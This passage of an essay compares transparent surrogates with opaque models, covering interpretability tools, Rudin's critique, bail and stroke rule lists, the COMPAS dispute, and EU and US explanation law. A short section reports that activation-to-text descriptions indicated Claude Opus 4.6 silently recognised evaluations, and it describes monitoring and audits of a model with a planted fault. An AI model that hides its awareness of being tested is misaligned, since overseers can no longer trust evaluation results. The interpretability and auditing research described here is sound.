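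To extend this work to ordinary models, Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's internal numbers into the other's. Training rewards keeping the dense model's output nearly the same when a translated set of numbers replaces the original at one point. Such a sparse model would be a surrogate, but the results are preliminary. Sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues had not found a way to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

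### Reading neurons and translating activity into text

Some researchers now study a model's own neurons instead of training a replacement. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons can describe a model's activity as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder, a trained tool related to the transcoder. Tracing a circuit through the neurons removes the reconstruction error, although a diagram of a few neurons still omits the rest. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

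Another approach, described by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), produces ordinary sentences. They train one copy of a language model to turn the target's internal numbers into a text description, and a second copy to turn the description back into numbers. Training rewards close reconstruction, so it does not directly require the text to be true or even readable. Dubach reports in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (2026) that the reconstructions account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the original numbers.

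Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran something close to a user test, in which AI agents investigated a model that other researchers had planted a hidden fault in. Agents with the text descriptions found the cause more often than agents with other tools. This shows that the descriptions contain useful information, but not that people would draw correct conclusions from them.

The descriptions are also noisy. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they indicated that the model recognised a test without saying so. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) reports that such signs appeared in more than 5 per cent of cases on 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with a background rate of 4 per cent in ordinary use. If 5 per cent of cases on an evaluation were flagged, the background rate would account for about four in five of those flags. A single description is therefore weak evidence, though a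 difference between two large sets of cases can still be informative.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, because this has proved difficult. The team now favours work that could improve safety within 18 months. A Google DeepMind team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Lindsey reports that translating internal activity into text is proving more tractable, and that Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on it. Tools that do this are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

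Toy models are incomplete by design, so the difficulty of giving a complete account is not an objection to them. The translation tools are not toy models, even when their sentences are readable, because the network that writes each description started as a copy of the target and is about as opaque.

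## Choosing between explaining the opaque model and replacing it

A lender with a faithful tree could switch off the network and let a tree make the decisions, instead of using the tree to explain the network. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, presents this choice as a dilemma for anyone who builds surrogates. If the surrogate matched the opaque model completely, nobody would need the opaque model. Any surrogate that falls short of a complete match is wrong in places and may mislead people who rely on it.

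### When the surrogate is nearly always right

If a transparent surrogate matched the opaque model perfectly, an owner free to choose between them would use the surrogate. When the match is only close, the choice depends on how accurate each model is, and the surrogate's fidelity to the opaque model does not determine which is more accurate.

The two models can differ in accuracy only on the 100 applicants about whom they disagree. Suppose the network was right about 55 of these and the tree about 45, bringing their totals to 850 and 840 correct. If the models were equally good on such cases, the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √100, or 10. A difference of 10 could therefore easily be due to chance, and the lender would have little reason to keep the network. If the counts were 65 and 35, the network would almost certainly be better, and switching to the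 tree would cause about 30 more mistakes per 1,000 applicants.

A surrogate is also an odd starting point for a replacement, because it copies its target's mistakes. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites a study by Dhami and Ayton which found that small decision trees accurately model British judges' bail decisions. Such a tree would be a good surrogate, but a court that adopted it would repeat the judges' mistakes. It is usually better to fit a replacement to outcomes. One exception is Craven and Shavlik's heart data, where the tree extracted from a network was more accurate than one learned from the records.

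Many people who need to understand an opaque model cannot replace it. A loan applicant has to deal with the network the lender uses, and so does a journalist investigating it. A regulator may be able to order a replacement, but first needs to know what the present system does. Even if a faithful tree could do the network's job, these people would still need to understand the network.

### When the surrogate is sometimes wrong

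Rudin considers a surrogate that agrees with its target 90 per cent of the time. A tenth of its explanations are wrong, so she concludes that people can't trust the explanations, and therefore can't trust the opaque model either.

Neither conclusion follows from the 90 per cent figure alone. The lender knows roughly where its tree fails, and can tell readers that the tree matched the network for 96 per cent of applicants in one branch and 74 per cent in another. Fleisher and Sullivan would add that a model can be false without being faulty, since the gas law is false too. A poor explanation also isn't evidence of a poor network. The lender can judge the network partly by its record of predicting repayment, although a model with a good record can still have learned a dangerous pattern, as the pneumonia model did when it rated asthma patients as safer.

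Rudin's better argument is that a surrogate can approximate a model while using inputs the model doesn't use. Most models that predict whether someone will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. In her data, both are correlated with race, so a surrogate could match such a model fairly well with a rule that predicts arrest because the person is black. A judge or defendant who took that rule as the model's reason would be badly misinformed. Rudin suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

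The lender could adopt her wording without losing anything. But an owner who can experiment on the opaque model can go beyond a summary and find out which inputs are real reasons for its decisions.

Some of Rudin's practical objections apply even to a very faithful surrogate. An engineer looking for a fault has to check two models instead of one. People also have to combine a model's output with facts the model lacks, so they need to know which facts it already uses. For example, a judge who sees a risk score for a defendant charged with an unusually serious crime should raise her estimate only if the score doesn't already account for the charge. She can check this directly if the model is transparent. If she has only a surrogate that omits the charge, she can't tell whether the opaque model uses it, because the omission may be one of the surrogate's simplifications.

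### What replacement costs in accuracy

Rudin argues that people generally don't have to choose between accuracy and transparency. She says complex and simple models usually perform about equally well when the inputs are meaningful facts in a table. When her team was predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. Being able to interpret the results helped the team more than the choice of algorithm did, because it exposed errors in the data that they could correct.

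Two of Páez's paradigm cases bear on this claim. Both are simple models fitted to outcomes, so they show what is lost by replacing an opaque model, not how well a surrogate can imitate one. *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2017) studied 165,000 cases of people charged with non-violent offences. A judge had to decide whether to release each defendant without bail, and some of those released later failed to appear in court. The researchers trained a random forest on 64 facts about the charges and the defendant, then built a checklist from only two of them.

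| Age | Points | Earlier failures to appear | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | One | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | Two | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | Three | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | Four or more | 10 |

One version of the rule releases anyone with fewer than 10.5 points. A 40-year-old who has missed court once scores 8 and goes free, but a 23-year-old with the same record scores 12 and has to post bail. The judges released 69 per cent of defendants, and 13.3 per cent of all defendants missed a court date. Jung and colleagues estimate that under the rule these figures would be 84 per cent and 13.6 per cent. At every rate of release, the rule did almost exactly as well as the random forest.

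These are estimates because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The researchers filled the gaps with a statistical model, which assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the judge and the outcome. To test how much their estimates depended on this assumption, they imagined a hidden factor that doubled the odds of release and could double or halve the odds of missing court. The estimates typically moved by about half a percentage point. With tripling instead of doubling, they moved by about one point.

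The bail result does not fully carry over to other problems. Jung and colleagues compared forests with checklists of at most five inputs on 22 public data sets, using the AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The checklists averaged 87 per cent, about the same as logistic regressions that used all the inputs, but the forests averaged 92 per cent. Páez's description of the method as competitive with opaque algorithms in these domains is generous, given the five-point gap.

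Jung and colleagues also explain mathematically why the loss is not larger. Suppose that simplifying a model adds random error to its scores, and let *γ* be the variance of that error divided by the variance of the original scores among cases with the same outcome. If both follow bell curves and the error is independent of the scores, then

AUC of the simple model = Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(AUC of the full model) / √(1 + *γ*)),

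where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a full model at 0.92 and *γ* at 0.5, the simple model still reaches 0.87. The assumption of random error matters, though. If the checklist omits a fact that is important for one small group, its errors will all fall on that group.

*Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (Letham, Rudin and colleagues, 2015) applies its method to the records of 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Of these patients, 14 per cent had a stroke within a year. From more than 4,000 possible inputs, the method produced a list of seven lines. The first gives a 58.9 per cent risk of stroke to patients over 60 with paralysis on one side of the body, and the last gives 8.7 per cent to patients not covered by an earlier line.

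| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.774 |
| Logistic regression with a penalty on inputs | 0.767 |
| Rule list | 0.756 |
| CHADS<sub>2</sub>, a score that doctors already used | 0.721 |
| Standard decision tree | 0.704 |

A version of the method that averages over many lists scored 0.775, level with the forest, but Letham and colleagues acknowledge that it is no longer interpretable. For men alone, the gap between the single list and the forest widened to 3.5 points (0.738 against 0.773), though scores varied by nearly 3 points between test groups. A hospital that already has the forest would lose a little accuracy by switching to the list, while one that uses CHADS<sub>2</sub> would gain some without giving up simplicity.

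Results from 2025 and 2026 favor replacing the opaque model in some cases but not in others. In Eshbaugh's study of Californian house prices, a linear surrogate outperformed the neural network it approximated in the richest areas, which the network had not seen in training. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* cites an experiment in which military officers trained in simple rules decided as accurately as officers trained in more complex methods. On language tasks, simple models still perform much worse than opaque ones, and Gao and colleagues' readable sparse transformers are far smaller than commercial models. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains with images, though she thinks designers can build some interpretability into those models without losing accuracy.

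Rudin considers two possible laws. One would forbid an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions whenever a transparent one performs equally well. The weaker one would make any organisation that introduces an opaque model report how accurate transparent methods are on the same task. The second seems easier to defend, because it would show everyone how much accuracy a transparent model loses without fixing in advance how much loss is acceptable. It would also force organisations to try building a transparent model. According to Rudin, many researchers no longer try because they believe it would be less accurate. She admits that building one takes expertise and computing time, and that companies which sell predictions may lose their profits if a customer can copy the model onto a card.

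### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Its maker, Northpointe (now equivant), keeps the formula secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the scores were biased against black defendants. ProPublica could neither inspect nor replace COMPAS, but its evidence included a regression that was in effect a transparent approximation of the tool.

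ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports a regression on data from 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The regression estimated the chance of a medium or high score from race, sex, age, number of earlier offences, seriousness of the charge, and whether the person reoffended within two years. The weight on being black was 0.477, which multiplies the odds of such a score by e<sup>0.477</sup>, or 1.61.

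ProPublica reported this as black defendants being 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score. That figure is correct for one kind of defendant, a man aged 25 to 45 with no earlier offences, a felony charge and no new offence. The regression gives him a 17.9 per cent chance of a higher score if he is white and 25.9 per cent if he is black. With five earlier offences, the chances are 45 per cent if he is white and 57 per cent if he is black, so the relative difference falls to 26 per cent.

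Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, reproduced a large weight on race but rejected the conclusion that COMPAS depends on race. In Broward County, race is correlated with age and criminal history, so an approximation that models age badly can put weight on race even if the real formula never uses it. Northpointe's documentation describes a formula in which each year of age has the same effect, but they found signs that the effect shrinks with age. Judging from the lowest scores at each age, the raw score seemed to fall by 0.056 a year up to about 33, by 0.032 a year up to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that.

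They then subtracted this estimated effect of age and tried to predict the rest of the score with and without race. With their best method, the typical error was 0.520 without race and 0.506 with it. For each model that used race, there was another that did almost as well without it. They conclude that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly once age and criminal history are taken into account.

They are wrong that ProPublica assumed a linear effect of age, since its published table divides age into three bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. But these bands treat a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old alike, so the worry about age remains. ProPublica's regression also includes offences committed after the scores were calculated, which could not have been inputs to them. The regression was therefore better suited to testing whether black and white defendants with similar histories got different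 scores than to working out the formula. It provides some evidence of a difference in scores but cannot show that race was an input.

The same caution applies to the reply. An accurate approximation without race does not prove that COMPAS ignores race, because other inputs could stand in for it. A small change in average error can also matter. If two equally large groups differed by a constant 0.24 points, adding race could reduce the error from 0.520 to only 0.506, yet 0.24 points is as much as the score changes over four years of age for someone in their twenties. Rudin and colleagues had none of the 12 answers about work and education that feed into the score, and acknowledge that nobody outside the company can verify their hypotheses. Changing one input and running COMPAS again would settle the question. The lender can run this experiment on its own network, but neither side could run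 it on COMPAS.

ProPublica also had evidence that did not depend on the regression. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45 per cent of black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. These figures compare scores with outcomes, so calculating them requires no assumptions about COMPAS's formula. What they imply about fairness is disputed. Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by this measure, and *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* argues that ProPublica failed to show any racial bias.

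Rudin would end the argument over COMPAS by replacing it. She reports that a list of three rules is about as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward data. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. Everyone can see that race is not in the list and can argue about whether age and arrests should be.

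A short list of inputs also leaves less room for clerical errors. Rudin counts more than 130 factors in COMPAS, so if clerks mistyped 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms would contain a mistake. The company equivant objects in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of these questions do not enter the risk score. Rudin and colleagues' own table supports this, listing 26 questionnaire items behind the general score. With two measures of age added, there are 28 inputs. At the same error rate, about a quarter of forms would have a mistake that could affect the score, which is still a lot for decisions about someone's liberty. One prisoner who was denied parole later found a mistake on his form, but could not show that it had changed his score because the formula was secret.

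COMPAS might not need a surrogate. According to Rudin, its documentation suggests that people could understand the formula if the company published it. COMPAS is opaque because it is a trade secret, and publishing the formula would remove that kind of opacity without reducing its accuracy.

### What the law asks of an explanation

Rudin complained in 2018 that European law did not make clear whether an explanation had to be accurate or faithful to the model. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are made without human involvement and have legal or similarly serious effects. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

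A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit too poor. The assessor, Dun & Bradstreet, told her it had weighted certain facts about her equally, and gave her a score that suggested very good credit. An Austrian court asked what explanation Dun & Bradstreet owed her.

The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough. It also held that if the Austrian court confirmed that the score Dun & Bradstreet gave her differed from the assessment that led to the refusal, the company had to explain why.

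Trade secrets do not override this right. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The ruling also binds other national courts that face a similar question, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

The judgment does not discuss surrogates, but its demand for a concise account favours a small tree over the network's millions of numbers. However, the words "actually applied" count against a tree that matches the network's output by using different inputs from those the network uses. A lender that relied on its tree would be safer if experiments had confirmed that each question on the applicant's path affects the network's output. The lender could also follow the Court's suggestion about different data without a tree, by changing the applicant's details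 and running the network again.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give the principal reasons for refusing credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied this requirement to opaque models in a 2022 circular, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions*. The bureau said lenders could not excuse a failure to give reasons by claiming that their technology was too complicated to understand. It added in a note that explanation methods only approximate a model, that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, and that this may be impossible with less interpretable models.

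The CFPB withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025, one of 67 documents it withdrew that day (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, which the withdrawal did not change. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court, but a lender can no longer treat the note on approximations as the regulator's current position.

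The lender's tree would be a poor source of reasons for such notices. The network refused 300 of the 1,000 applicants, but the tree would have approved 60 of those 300, so one refused applicant in five would get no reason from the tree, despite its fidelity of 90 per cent. For the other 240, a question on the tree gives a true reason only if the network's decision depends on the answer. The lender could find reasons for all 300 by experimenting on the network one application at a time. If it let the tree make the decisions instead, each applicant's path through the tree would show how the decision was actually made.
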